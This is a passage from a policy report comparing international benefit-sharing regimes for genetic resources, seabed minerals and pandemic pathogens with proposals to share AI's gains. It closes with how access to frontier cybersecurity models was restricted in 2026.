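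Voluntary stakes create a different problem if only some companies give them. A government that owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic would gain if it approved OpenAI's models first. Even if officials ignored the money, Anthropic would have reason to doubt their decisions. Anthropic reportedly wasn't discussing such a donation in July.

Taxes don't remove the conflict either. If AI replaced so many workers that the government relied on taxing AI companies to fund a basic income, it would depend on them far more than if it held a 5% stake in OpenAI. Broad taxes, such as a higher capital gains tax on all assets, would make the government less dependent on one industry. A public fund could also reduce this dependence by holding non-voting shares in many kinds of company and basing its payments on an average over several years, so that one safety decision had little effect on the next payment.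 OpenAI's diversified fund is closer to this than Sanders's, but a donation from OpenAI alone would pay each American about $6 a year.

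## What have the Nagoya Protocol and the seabed treaty delivered?

Most of the ownership and tax plans above would pay people in only one country. Poor countries have tried since the 1960s to win a share of other countries' technological gains by treaty, and two of the resulting treaties are old enough to judge. The Nagoya Protocol makes companies pay for genetic material they take from another country, and has raised about $54 million in roughly a decade. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea was supposed to make seabed miners sell their technology to the rest of the world, but governments dropped that duty before anyone had invoked it.

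### A contract for every sample

Governments adopted the Nagoya Protocol in 2010 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, and it came into force in 2014. Its rule of permission and payment is called access and benefit-sharing.

Suppose a European detergent maker wants to collect bacteria from a Kenyan lake, hoping to find an enzyme that removes stains in cold water.

1. The company asks Kenya's authorities for "prior informed consent", explaining what it will collect and why.
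2. It negotiates "mutually agreed terms", a contract that covers payments, research partnerships and the ownership of any patents.
3. Kenya issues a permit. It can publish the permit in an international online register, so that the company can prove its right to the bacteria elsewhere.
4. The company's home government checks that it has consent and a contract. In the European Union, users must declare this once during research and again at the final stage of product development.
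5. The company pays what the contract specifies, or provides something else, such as training or research results.

The terms vary by contract. One Ethiopian agreement included $50,000 upfront, $2,000 a year and 3.5% of net profits, according to the CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026).

Many countries have only some of these measures. Of the protocol's 142 parties, 74 told the Secretariat that they require consent, and 65 have at least one checkpoint. If the company's home country has no checkpoint, Kenya has to discover a breach for itself and then probably sue abroad. The United States hasn't joined the protocol or the Convention, so it has no treaty duty to check American companies.

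### What the contracts have paid

Governments had to file their first full reports on the Nagoya Protocol by 2026. Van Vooren and Gevrenova (2026), lawyers at a firm that advises industry, reviewed 103 of these reports and found that 65 countries had access and benefit-sharing laws but only 22 had received any money. Those 22 received about $54 million in total, or roughly $6 million a year, which averages $96,000 a year for each country with a law. India received about $35 million of the total, but part of that didn't come from abroad, because Indian law also charges Indian companies.

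The real total is somewhat higher, because South Korea withholds its figures to protect trade secrets and South Africa leaves out money paid directly to people who harvest plants. It may also be too early to judge, since a drug can take more than ten years to reach the market. So far 22 countries have reported access fees or upfront payments, and 12 have reported milestone payments, royalties or licence fees, which are the most likely to grow if a product succeeds.

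Benefits other than money are more common. The CBD Secretariat counted 59 countries that had received them, mostly as research results, joint publications and training. In Ethiopia, a sandalwood project created over 130 permanent jobs and paid for the electricity that gives one village a 24-hour water supply. Governments reported these benefits themselves, and it is hard to tell how many would have come from ordinary scientific cooperation anyway.

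Complying with the system is also expensive. Van Vooren and Gevrenova estimate from their legal practice that a large company spends between several hundred thousand and several million dollars a year on compliance, and that a few spend over $10 million. Industry wants a simpler system, so its lawyers have a reason to stress these costs. But even if the highest figures are double the true ones, two such companies would spend more on compliance than all 22 countries receive.

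Scientists complain about delays. *When the cure kills* (Prathapan et al., 2018), a Science article with 172 co-signatories, argued that national laws made under the Convention were obstructing biodiversity research, including taxonomists' non-commercial work of naming species. Its evidence was a set of cases, which doesn't show how long the average applicant waits. The Secretariat's findings make the complaint plausible, though. Officials in several countries said they lacked the specialists in genetics and contract law needed to handle applications. Most permits that countries reported were for non-commercial purposes, so much of the work of handling applications goes into requests that are unlikely to produce any money.

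Avoidance is harder to measure, since a company that decides not to collect in Kenya leaves no record there. Van Vooren and Gevrenova say that in their experience companies aren't avoiding payment, but that experience comes largely from companies that hire lawyers to help them comply. A company can also stay within the law by collecting in another country. Twenty-one of the reporting countries don't require consent, and more than half of those 21 belong to the UN's group of Western states. A company can also download a gene's sequence instead of collecting a sample.

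### A gene without the sample

Scientists who study a bacterium usually sequence its DNA and post the result, called digital sequence data or digital sequence information, in a public database. The detergent maker can download the sequence free, order a synthetic copy of the gene and grow the enzyme in its own microbes, without visiting Kenya or handling the original bacterium. The Nagoya Protocol covers genetic material, and several governments with large biotechnology industries have argued that it doesn't cover sequences because they are only information.

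Other governments disagree. Of the 22 countries that reported receiving money, 14 have laws that also cover sequence data, including Brazil and India. But downloads are harder to police than physical collection, because a country can't see who downloads a file. Negotiating a contract for each sequence would also be unworkable, since researchers may compare thousands of sequences from dozens of countries to find a common pattern for a single product, and many older database records don't name a country.

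In November 2024, governments meeting in Cali, Colombia, agreed on a levy instead. The Cali Fund asks companies in sectors that rely on sequence data to pay a suggested 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue, regardless of which sequences they use. The sectors include pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology, and AI services related to sequence data. A company should pay if its three-year averages exceed at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Universities and public databases are exempt. At least half of the money should go to indigenous peoples and local communities.

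The fund's designers thought it might raise $1 billion a year. By 20 October 2026 it had collected $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Its accounts, in the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report of the Administrative Agent* (2026), show that it ended 2025 with $997, which was a $1,000 payment from the British firm TierraViva AI plus $7 in interest, minus a $10 fee. Two more companies paid in 2026. At the revenue rate, a company with $50 million in sales would owe $50,000, about seven times the fund's total receipts.

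The main reason is that payment is voluntary. In an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI said a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. A policy adviser at another organisation said no country had, or was even discussing, a law encouraging companies to contribute. A campaigner quoted in Scoop's *Decisions On Climate-Biodiversity Alignment & Indigenous Rights Welcomed* blamed rich countries for blocking compulsory payments.

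Companies also worry about paying twice, because a certificate from the fund doesn't necessarily release them from national laws. The pharmaceutical industry argues that the fund rests on wrong assumptions about how companies use sequence data to discover drugs. Its objection to the levy's breadth has merit, because a drugmaker that used sequence data for one product in fifty would be asked to pay on its income from all fifty. CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, a draft decision for the October 2026 biodiversity conference, called for a study of contributions based on particular products and services. Those would be fairer, but someone would have to find out which products relied on sequence data, which the levy was designed to avoid.

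Third World Network reported the opposite complaint from environmental groups, who object that the fund's founding agreement treats the payments as donations. If they are right, a company that stops paying breaks no obligation. A quick fix looks unlikely, since the next conference is in 2028, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

The Cali Fund shows that a voluntary levy can fail almost completely, but compulsory levies have done better. Germany has charged makers of recording equipment since the 1960s, because nobody could track what people copied at home, and the money goes to the owners of the copied works. A legal duty doesn't guarantee large sums, however. Since 2015 Brazil has charged companies 1% of net revenue from finished products that use its genetic heritage, yet it reported receiving only about $2 million over 25 years. Brazilian law exempts small firms, and the figure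 leaves out the support that other companies may give to conservation projects instead of paying cash.

### Minerals that belonged to everyone

Under the Nagoya Protocol, a gene belongs to the country where it was found. The seabed regime started from the opposite idea. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that seabed minerals beyond any country's jurisdiction were "the common heritage of mankind". Investors were interested in potato-sized nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese, several kilometres down on the Pacific floor. Only companies from a few industrial countries had any prospect of reaching them.

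The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention created the International Seabed Authority to license mining, and an international company, the Enterprise, to mine on everyone's behalf. Each applicant for a licence had to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority would license one half and reserve the other for the Enterprise or a developing country.

Mining a reserved site requires technology, so the Convention also made technology transfer compulsory. A licensed company had to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise on fair and reasonable commercial terms if the Enterprise couldn't buy an equivalent on the open market. A developing country that mined a reserved site could claim the same right to buy. The company could use a supplier's equipment only if the supplier promised in writing to sell it on the same terms. These duties lasted until ten years after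 the Enterprise began commercial production.

The United States refused to sign the seabed treaty. President Reagan objected to the duty to transfer technology, the limits on production and the possibility that later amendments would bind the country without its consent. Britain and West Germany also stayed out. All three had an outside option, a way to mine the seabed without accepting the treaty. The US Congress had passed its own seabed mining law in 1980, and in 1984 eight industrial countries agreed to respect each other's claims.

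By late 1993, 60 countries had ratified the Convention, enough for it to take effect a year later. Nearly all were developing countries, so the mining regime would have had hardly any miners and few members who could afford to fund it. In July 1994 governments therefore adopted an agreement that rewrote the seabed rules. It cancelled the duty to transfer technology, the production limits and the obligation on governments to finance the Enterprise. Developing countries would have to buy technology on the open market or find partners for joint ventures, and the Authority could only ask companies and their governments to cooperate. By 1997 Germany, Japan, France and Britain had joined.

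The technology duty was one of several reasons the original treaty failed. Metal prices had fallen since the 1970s, which made the nodules less attractive, and industrial countries had other objections too. The United States still hasn't joined, more than thirty years after the duty was removed. No one knows whether the duty would have worked, because the Enterprise never mined anything that required the technology.

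The new version of the seabed treaty brought in more countries but hasn't produced much to share. By the end of 2025 the Authority had issued about 30 exploration contracts but no licence for commercial mining, so there were no royalties. Nauru and Tonga have sponsored exploration of reserved sites, but subsidiaries of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, hold the contracts. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the 1980 American law, which still gives companies a route outside the treaty. The Metals Company applied for a permit within days.

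### Is training data like a gene sequence?

Training data resembles genetic sequence data in some ways. Copying a web page doesn't use it up, and once a copy is public, its author can't see who trains a model on it. A model draws on millions of documents, and developers usually can't say which of them produced a particular answer. A developer that used text from 10 million websites and spent $100 negotiating with each would spend $1 billion before paying any author. A levy on developers would avoid most of that cost.

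Benefit sharing for genetic resources may apply directly to some AI developers. A company that trains a protein-design model on public databases is using digital sequence data, and it may be in one of the sectors asked to pay into the Cali Fund.

As with the taxes described earlier, the amount owed would depend heavily on whether the levy fell on revenue or profit. At the Cali Fund's rates, a developer with $50 billion in revenue and no profit would owe $50 million under a revenue levy and nothing under a profit levy.

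Individual claims can still work for owners who are easy to identify and can enforce their rights in court. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies of roughly 500,000 books, about 28 times the total countries have reported receiving under the Nagoya Protocol. The writers had an enforceable law in the company's own country, whereas Kenya has none when an American firm downloads a genetic sequence. But the settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office, so a Nigerian novelist who had never registered there would get nothing.

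The analogy between genetic resources and training data fails because most training text has no country of origin. The Convention on Biological Diversity recognises Kenya's right to control access to a bacterium from a Kenyan lake. But a Kenyan living in Canada might write about an Indian film on a website hosted in Virginia. None of the four governments has an obvious claim to that text, and the copyright normally belongs to the writer.

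A levy on training data would therefore need another way to divide the money. The CBD draft contains a temporary formula for the half of the Cali Fund that goes to countries. It allocates 70% according to an index of biodiversity, 20% equally and 10% according to national income. The nearest equivalent of the biodiversity index would be the amount of text each country had produced. That would send most of the money to rich countries, which is a problem with the argument from contribution described earlier. Dividing the money according to population or poverty would help poor countries more, but the levy would then be a tax for foreign aid, and it might be simpler to argue for it on those grounds.

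Some data does have a clear source and a guardian. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has recorded a large collection of Māori speech and licenses it only for uses that benefit Māori. The hospital network similarly holds the only copies of its patients' scans. If its patients agreed and it could protect their privacy, it might exchange the use of those scans for help with security or cheap access to the resulting model. A Nagoya-style contract would suit both organizations. The hospital network would need to negotiate before sharing the scans, since it would have little to bargain with once copies had spread.

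### Could a treaty make developers share their models?

A treaty could oblige every frontier developer to license its best model to poor countries on fair terms. If the United States and China refused to sign, it would bind hardly any of the companies that have such models, even if every other country joined. China has joined both the Nagoya Protocol and the Law of the Sea Convention, but the United States has joined neither.

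Countries without frontier AI developers would have less leverage over AI than they had over the seabed. A mining company needs secure title to a site before it can borrow billions of dollars, and title isn't secure if most of the world disputes it. This gave industrial countries a reason to keep negotiating after 1982. AI developers need no such title. Other countries can still restrict access to their markets, and a few control something developers depend on, as the Netherlands does with the machines that make advanced chips, but a country such as Malawi has very little to withhold.

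*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes reversing the incentive by offering advanced chips to countries that accept international safety rules and denying them to those that don't. The countries that control the technology would then have a reason to support the treaty, because they would be selling the chips on conditions they had helped to write. They would also still decide who gets the chips, which is roughly what developing countries were trying to escape in 1982.

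A duty to hand over models would also raise a security objection that was less serious for mining equipment, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Even the 1982 Convention let governments withhold information if disclosing it would harm their essential security interests. A state with frontier AI would insist on the same exception, and would probably apply it first to the models that other countries most wanted.

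## How do countries trade pathogen samples for vaccines?

A country such as Malawi has little to withhold from an AI developer, but in 2007 Indonesia could withhold virus samples that makers of influenza vaccine needed. H5N1 bird flu had killed more people there than anywhere else, and the virus was still changing, so researchers needed new samples from Indonesian patients. Indonesia stopped sending them. The agreement that eventually followed has raised more than six times as much money as countries have reported receiving under the Nagoya Protocol, and includes promises of vaccine for the next influenza pandemic.

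### Indonesia stops sharing

For about 50 years, countries had sent influenza viruses free to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO), which made them available to vaccine companies. Indonesia did the same after its first human cases of H5N1 in July 2005. CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008) summarises the grievances that Indonesian officials later published. Foreign scientists had presented research on Indonesian viruses at conferences without asking or even telling Indonesia. Then, in late 2006, officials learned that an Australian company planned to make a vaccine from a virus Indonesia had given to WHO's network. WHO's guidance had said that its laboratories wouldn't pass viruses to outsiders without the supplying country's consent.

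On 7 February 2007 Indonesia announced that it had stopped sharing its flu viruses with WHO. According to Time's *A New Flu Fight*, it also announced then that the American company Baxter would develop a vaccine from its strains and help it with manufacturing. Indonesia could now get something in return for its viruses without going through WHO.

Indonesia claimed sovereignty over the H5N1 viruses, borrowing the principle from the Convention on Biological Diversity. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, objected that the convention protects resources that a country has looked after, whereas H5N1 had come from outside the country and everyone wanted to get rid of it. The United States argued that new international health rules obliged countries to share samples without conditions. But the rules mention only "public health information",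 and Indonesia replied that this doesn't include viruses.

Fidler's point weakens the claim that Indonesia owned the virus, but Indonesia's complaint about reciprocity doesn't depend on ownership. It was supplying the raw material for a vaccine that its own people would probably be among the last to receive. Withholding samples was still a dangerous way to press the complaint, because it left everyone, including Indonesians, with less warning if the virus began to spread more easily.

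In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, prepare to make vaccines. The offer didn't settle the dispute. In May governments agreed to negotiate a fairer system, and the talks took four more years.

### Two contracts and an annual bill

The result was the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. It covers influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic, and it replaced free sharing with two standard contracts.

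One contract, SMTA1, covers transfers between laboratories in WHO's influenza network. The country that supplies a virus agrees to let the other laboratories use it and pass it to companies that have signed the second contract. The laboratories agree not to seek patents on the virus itself.

The second contract, SMTA2, is for recipients outside the network, such as drug companies and universities. Under the terms WHO drew up, a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must accept at least two of these six commitments:

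- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it produces it
- reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral drugs
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries for a fair royalty
- license its technology free of charge

WHO can negotiate the percentages of vaccine doses that a company donates and reserves, each between 5% and 20%. A company that doesn't want to share its technology can choose these two commitments. Companies that make only diagnostic tests accept one commitment, such as donating test kits.

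Companies that use the network also make an annual payment, which WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework* describes as money for countries with weak defences. Governments set the total, originally about $28 million a year, at half the network's running costs. The payments have raised $350 million so far and supported 86 countries, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. WHO has also signed more than 100 SMTA2 contracts, which secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits. Five million courses would be enough for only about one in every 1,360 people in low- and middle-income countries.

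The framework has probably raised more money than the Nagoya Protocol because it is much easier to run. A company signs one contract with one organisation instead of negotiating over each sample, and WHO doesn't have to prove which virus led to which product. Influenza also changes so often that vaccine makers repeatedly need new viruses, so they have reason to keep paying.

The money has arrived, but the vaccine commitments are untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. The contracts bind companies but not the governments of the countries where their factories are, so a government could block the export of doses that a company had promised in good faith under SMTA2. In 2009 Australia made its main vaccine maker, CSL, meet domestic needs before it exported doses to the United States. In 2021 India held back exports of Covid-19 vaccine that poorer countries were counting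 on.

The contract also covers only physical virus samples, so a company that builds its vaccine from a genetic sequence in a public database doesn't have to sign.

### One billion doses

In May 2025 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which is meant to extend a similar bargain to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Under Article 12, each "participating manufacturer" would sign a binding contract with WHO ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). In a pandemic, the manufacturer would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests for the disease as it produced them. It would have to donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of WHO's share for purchase at affordable prices, with some flexibility for the manufacturer's circumstances. WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need.

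Suppose the world's manufacturers produce one billion doses of a vaccine.

| Who signs, and for how much | Donated to WHO | Reserved for WHO at affordable prices | Left for other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All manufacturers, at the full 20% | 100 million | 100 million | 800 million |
| All manufacturers, at the 10% minimum | 100 million | 0 | 900 million |
| Manufacturers of half the doses, at the full 20% | 50 million | 50 million | 900 million |

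Even 200 million doses would be only one dose for every 34 people in low- and middle-income countries. If each person needed two doses, WHO could protect 100 million people, enough to cover the world's health workers and some of the people most likely to die.

The timing of doses may matter as much as the number. If factories made 20 million doses a week for 50 weeks, WHO would receive 4 million every week, starting with the first. Without the contracts, poor countries might get the same number of doses, but only after manufacturers had filled richer buyers' orders, as happened with Covid-19.

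The number of manufacturers that sign also makes a large difference, and the word "participating" leaves open whether they must. WHO might not need many signatures. Healthcare Digital's *Inside Global Vaccine Manufacturing & Supply Chains* reports that ten companies make 78% of all vaccine doses. If a pandemic vaccine followed the same pattern and only those ten signed, WHO would get 156 million of the billion doses. But other companies might make much of the supply. Moderna, one of the most important producers of Covid-19 vaccine, had never brought a product to market before 2020.

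### Why the annex is late

The agreement leaves the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and countries can't sign the agreement until the annex is finished. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) calls this arrangement uncommon in international law. Negotiators were due to finish the annex by the World Health Assembly of May 2026, but on 1 May, WHO (2026) announced that they needed more time. The new deadline is the assembly of May 2027. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

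Negotiators mainly disagree about what a company must do before it gets a virus or a sequence. Under a January draft, countries would have a binding duty to share pathogens quickly, while benefit sharing would stay voluntary, according to the South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries. Its *Statement to IGWG5 on the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) adds that governments wouldn't have to make manufacturers sign contracts with WHO or enforce any contracts that manufacturers did sign. African countries rejected a later draft at the start of what was supposed to be the final round of talks, according to Health Policy Watch's *Tense Start to Final Pandemic Agreement Talks*.

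*Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the complete designs that both sides presented in July 2026. Under the African countries' "federated" model, samples and data would stay with the country that collected them or with a regional centre. A company would register once, accept the terms of whoever holds the data, and sign a contract with WHO to donate 10% of its products and sell another 10% at cost. The European Union's "hybrid" model assumes that scientists will go on sharing sequences through many channels. It would send physical samples through WHO-coordinated laboratories and impose different duties on different users, depending partly on whether there was an emergency.

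The EU and others worry that a centralised system would slow scientists down. African negotiators reply that a European network for human genetic data works in a similar way across 22 countries and answers queries in 5 to 30 minutes. That addresses computing time, but not the time a country might take to approve a user or a company's lawyers might take to read the terms. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network objects that the hybrid model is too loose, because it leaves a way to get samples without benefit-sharing conditions. Companies would presumably choose that route.

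The two sides also disagree about when each duty should begin. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that many countries, particularly developed ones, want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The EU fears that a government might otherwise not report a virus because nobody was ill yet. Other countries don't want to report every new virus they find in remote wildlife, and would assess the risk themselves first. Some developed countries also wanted access to pathogens that might cause smaller emergencies, but wouldn't promise vaccines until there was a full pandemic. One delegate said that developing countries wouldn't accept a duty to share on those terms. Their objection is understandable, since most outbreaks never become pandemics and they would usually get nothing in return.

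Drug companies accept setting aside some doses but oppose compulsory payments. Their trade body, the IFPMA, said in its *Statement on PABS Instrument at the sixth resumed meeting* (2026) that the agreement's set-asides reflect commitments the industry had already made. By July, its *Statement on PABS Instrument at the seventh meeting* (2026) was warning that compulsory payments would divert money from research into new vaccines and discourage companies from taking part. The concern is reasonable for diseases such as Ebola, which offer little profit. But Article 12 already lists annual monetary contributions among the benefits the annex must cover, so governments can't easily leave them out. The IFPMA also said the main obstacles to access had consistently been financing, regulation and delivery rather than supply. That is hard to reconcile with 2021, when rich countries had bought most of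 the early Covid-19 vaccine.

The November talks went better. The Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), and governments reaffirmed the May 2027 deadline.

The United States left WHO in January 2026 and has been arranging its own access to pathogen information. *African Countries Affirm Support for Multilateral Pandemic Agreement* (Health Policy Watch, November 2025) reported that the United States was asking several African governments to share information on dangerous pathogens in return for aid against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Several had little power to refuse. A separate deal with Baxter strengthened Indonesia's position in 2007, but the US deals could weaken the African countries' position in the Geneva negotiations, because a government that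 has already promised its pathogen data to the United States has less to withhold.

### The samples are dangerous too

A pathogen sample used to make a vaccine could cause an outbreak if a laboratory handled it carelessly. SMTA2 therefore requires recipients to follow WHO's guidelines and their own country's biosafety standards. They may normally pass a virus on only to someone who has also signed a contract with WHO, and they must report the transfer. These transfer rules help WHO track the viruses and collect what companies owe. Article 12 also requires the new annex to be consistent with existing rules on biosafety, biosecurity and the export of pathogens.

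Those rules are less effective at controlling genetic sequences. In 2017 Canadian scientists reported rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA that cost about $100,000. Few people have the skill to do this, but someone who does may need only the sequence file and a DNA supplier. Laboratory inspections and controls on shipping samples wouldn't stop them from downloading the file.

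Sequence databases have different access rules. GenBank, which the US government runs, lets anyone download sequences without registering. GISAID, which many scientists use for influenza and Covid-19, requires users to identify themselves and accept its terms. Pathoplexus lets the scientist who submits a sequence choose between open release and a period of restricted use. Article 12 requires the system to address both "traceability measures and open access to data", so supporters of tracking and supporters of open access can both cite it.

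The dispute about anonymous access is mostly about benefits, since a country can't ask a company to pay if it doesn't know who downloaded the sequence. A register of who downloads sequences could also help investigators after a deliberate attack, and it might deter some people with bad intentions. But it wouldn't show what anyone did with a file, and it wouldn't help if someone had posted a copy elsewhere. Checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA would address the danger more directly, though not all suppliers make them.

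Registration can also hinder research during an outbreak. The IFPMA says that restrictions on data during the recent Ebola response created uncertainty for researchers and could slow their work. It doesn't estimate the delay and has an interest in unrestricted data, but many academic scientists share its concern. Whoever runs a register can also exclude people from it, and some scientists have accused GISAID of cutting off users unfairly.

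The African model goes further than registration. Users would send their analysis to the country that holds the data and get back only the results, much like hosted access to an AI model. This may not suit vaccine makers, because a company that wants to make an mRNA vaccine needs part of the sequence itself, and the host no longer controls that part once the company has it.

Positions on openness are almost the reverse of those in AI. Many developing countries want to control access to pathogens while drug companies want open databases, but developers and frontier states control access to frontier models while many people in developing countries want open weights. Each side tends to favour controls on what it supplies. Under the pathogen bargain, poor countries hand over something dangerous and get back vaccines, which nobody can use as a weapon. Under a similar bargain over frontier models,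 poor countries could receive something dangerous. The closest AI equivalent of a vaccine would be a finished product, such as software repairs for a hospital.

### What could countries without frontier AI withhold?

Indonesia's refusal worked because vaccine makers needed its viruses, couldn't get the same ones elsewhere, and had no way to take them without its help. Genetic sequencing has since weakened that bargaining position. On 11 January 2020 a team in Shanghai published the sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 without waiting for official permission. Two days later Moderna and American government scientists had settled a vaccine's design without a sample of the virus.

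Some negotiators conclude that companies will get the sequences anyway. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Pakistan disagrees, because finding a sequence isn't the same as having lawful and traceable access to it. Companies value legal certainty and need live virus to test a vaccine properly, but a company that has already downloaded a sequence is unlikely to give up 20% of its production for permission to use it.

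Most of the **data** that trains AI models gives countries even less leverage, because developers have already copied it. The closest thing to a fresh virus sample is a collection that nobody else holds, such as the Māori recordings and patients' scans described earlier. A company building a medical product might offer a lot for scans, but a frontier developer could still build a frontier model without them.

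**Energy** is more promising, since developers are struggling to find enough electricity for their data centres. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates reportedly expected to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. But the Emirates also had a lot of money to invest, so the deal doesn't show what a country could get by offering electricity alone. Many poor countries can't reliably supply electricity to their own people, and developers can make possible hosts compete with each other. A host gains some leverage once the data centre is built, because the company can't move the building. But the company can still move much of the work to another country, and a host that changed the terms would find it harder to attract the next investor.

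Minerals can be very strong leverage for a country that dominates the supply. In October 2025 China announced wide controls on exports of rare earths, which chipmaking equipment needs. Within weeks it agreed to suspend them for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many more Chinese companies. China's leverage came largely from its refining industry, which takes years to build. China is also a frontier state. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and more than doubled the price in 2025 by restricting exports. But cobalt matters much more to makers of electric cars than to AI developers. Most countries that mine something useful to AI also have competitors willing to sell more.

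Market access gives leverage mainly to large countries. India has so many potential users that OpenAI offered people there a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan in late 2025, without any treaty. Malawi couldn't expect a similar offer. A government that blocked a foreign model would also hurt its own hospitals and businesses first, so a threat to do so is more credible if they can switch to another supplier, such as a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Competition between the United States and China therefore helps countries that neither could easily force to buy its models.

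In the pathogen talks, Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group, has proposed that governments let a company register or sell pandemic products only if it has a binding agreement with WHO on access to them. The rule would apply however the company got the virus or sequence, so public databases could stay open. This seems a better model for AI than a charge for data, because a government can refuse to buy a product even after its citizens' data has spread widely. A group of countries could, for instance, require every AI company that sells to their ministries to provide security repairs to public hospitals at a low price. All of them would have to insist on this condition, or a developer could sign with the least demanding countries and ignore the rest.

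**Cooperation on safety** is the hardest to value. Frontier states want other countries to investigate AI-enabled crime, stop smugglers from reselling restricted chips and refuse to host developers who are avoiding safety rules. A country with large data centres or a busy port has much more to offer than one with neither. Countries might also promise to follow safety rules in exchange for access to models. Threatening to withhold cooperation has the same drawback as Indonesia's refusal, because doing so would also endanger the country's own people.

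Countries with strong leverage can win benefits for other countries too. Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples led to a system that promises vaccine according to need, so a country that has never found a new influenza virus can still receive doses. If mineral producers or countries with large markets bargained with AI developers in the same way, Malawi could benefit even if it had nothing that developers want. But countries with leverage may prefer to bargain for themselves, as the Emirates did, and as Indonesia did with Baxter before the wider agreement.

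After an attack, the hospital network might be able to trade the malicious software and its records of how the intruders got in. Defenders elsewhere would want both quickly, much as vaccine makers want a new strain. An agreement made in advance could promise the network early repairs in return for prompt reports. The network's bargaining power would be modest, because attackers usually hit many targets and another victim may report first. Prompt reporting would still be worth rewarding, since a hospital that expects only embarrassment and lawsuits has good reason to keep quiet.

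## Whom do misuse controls cut off from AI's benefits?

In 2026 American AI companies, and later the US government, repeatedly decided who could use the most capable models. General-purpose models were unavailable for a few weeks at most, but nearly everyone has been barred from the strongest cybersecurity models since April. Small organisations outside the United States found it hardest to get access, and they had no say in the decisions.

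### Defenders first

On 7 April Anthropic began giving an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations that maintain widely used software, to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the video software FFmpeg was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

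OpenAI took a similar approach, releasing its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to selected users through an initiative called Daybreak. The policy writer Leicht describes this release in *Cut Off* and takes it as evidence that Anthropic's caution was not a one-off.

All 11 launch partners were based in the United States. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no access at the start, although it helps 27 governments prepare for attacks. Security start-ups in San Francisco and governments allied with the United States were also left out.

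Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the programme would add about 150 organisations from over 15 countries, including some in health care, water and power. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by this measure is a sensible way to ration a dangerous model, but no hospital network in Malawi could qualify, because the country has only about 22 million people. Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Its roughly 200 partners were at most one in a thousand of them.

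Price was another barrier. Once the free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens they sent and $125 for each million they received. At those prices, the month of moderate use that cost $18 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $150, and searching a large program for flaws takes far more tokens than moderate use does.

People outside the programme still get some of the benefit. If Mythos finds a flaw in Windows and Microsoft repairs it, a hospital receives the repair in an ordinary update without using the model. But no partner is likely to check the patient-records program that a local contractor wrote for the hospital ten years ago. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing them. Updates also help only those who install them. Attackers can compare the old and new versions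 of a program to work out what the repair fixed, so a hospital that is slow to install an update may be in more danger until it does.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with filters that, in the company's view, made it safe for general use. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans living abroad would have kept their access.

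Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. AI companies don't normally ask customers for their nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they now needed to check it.

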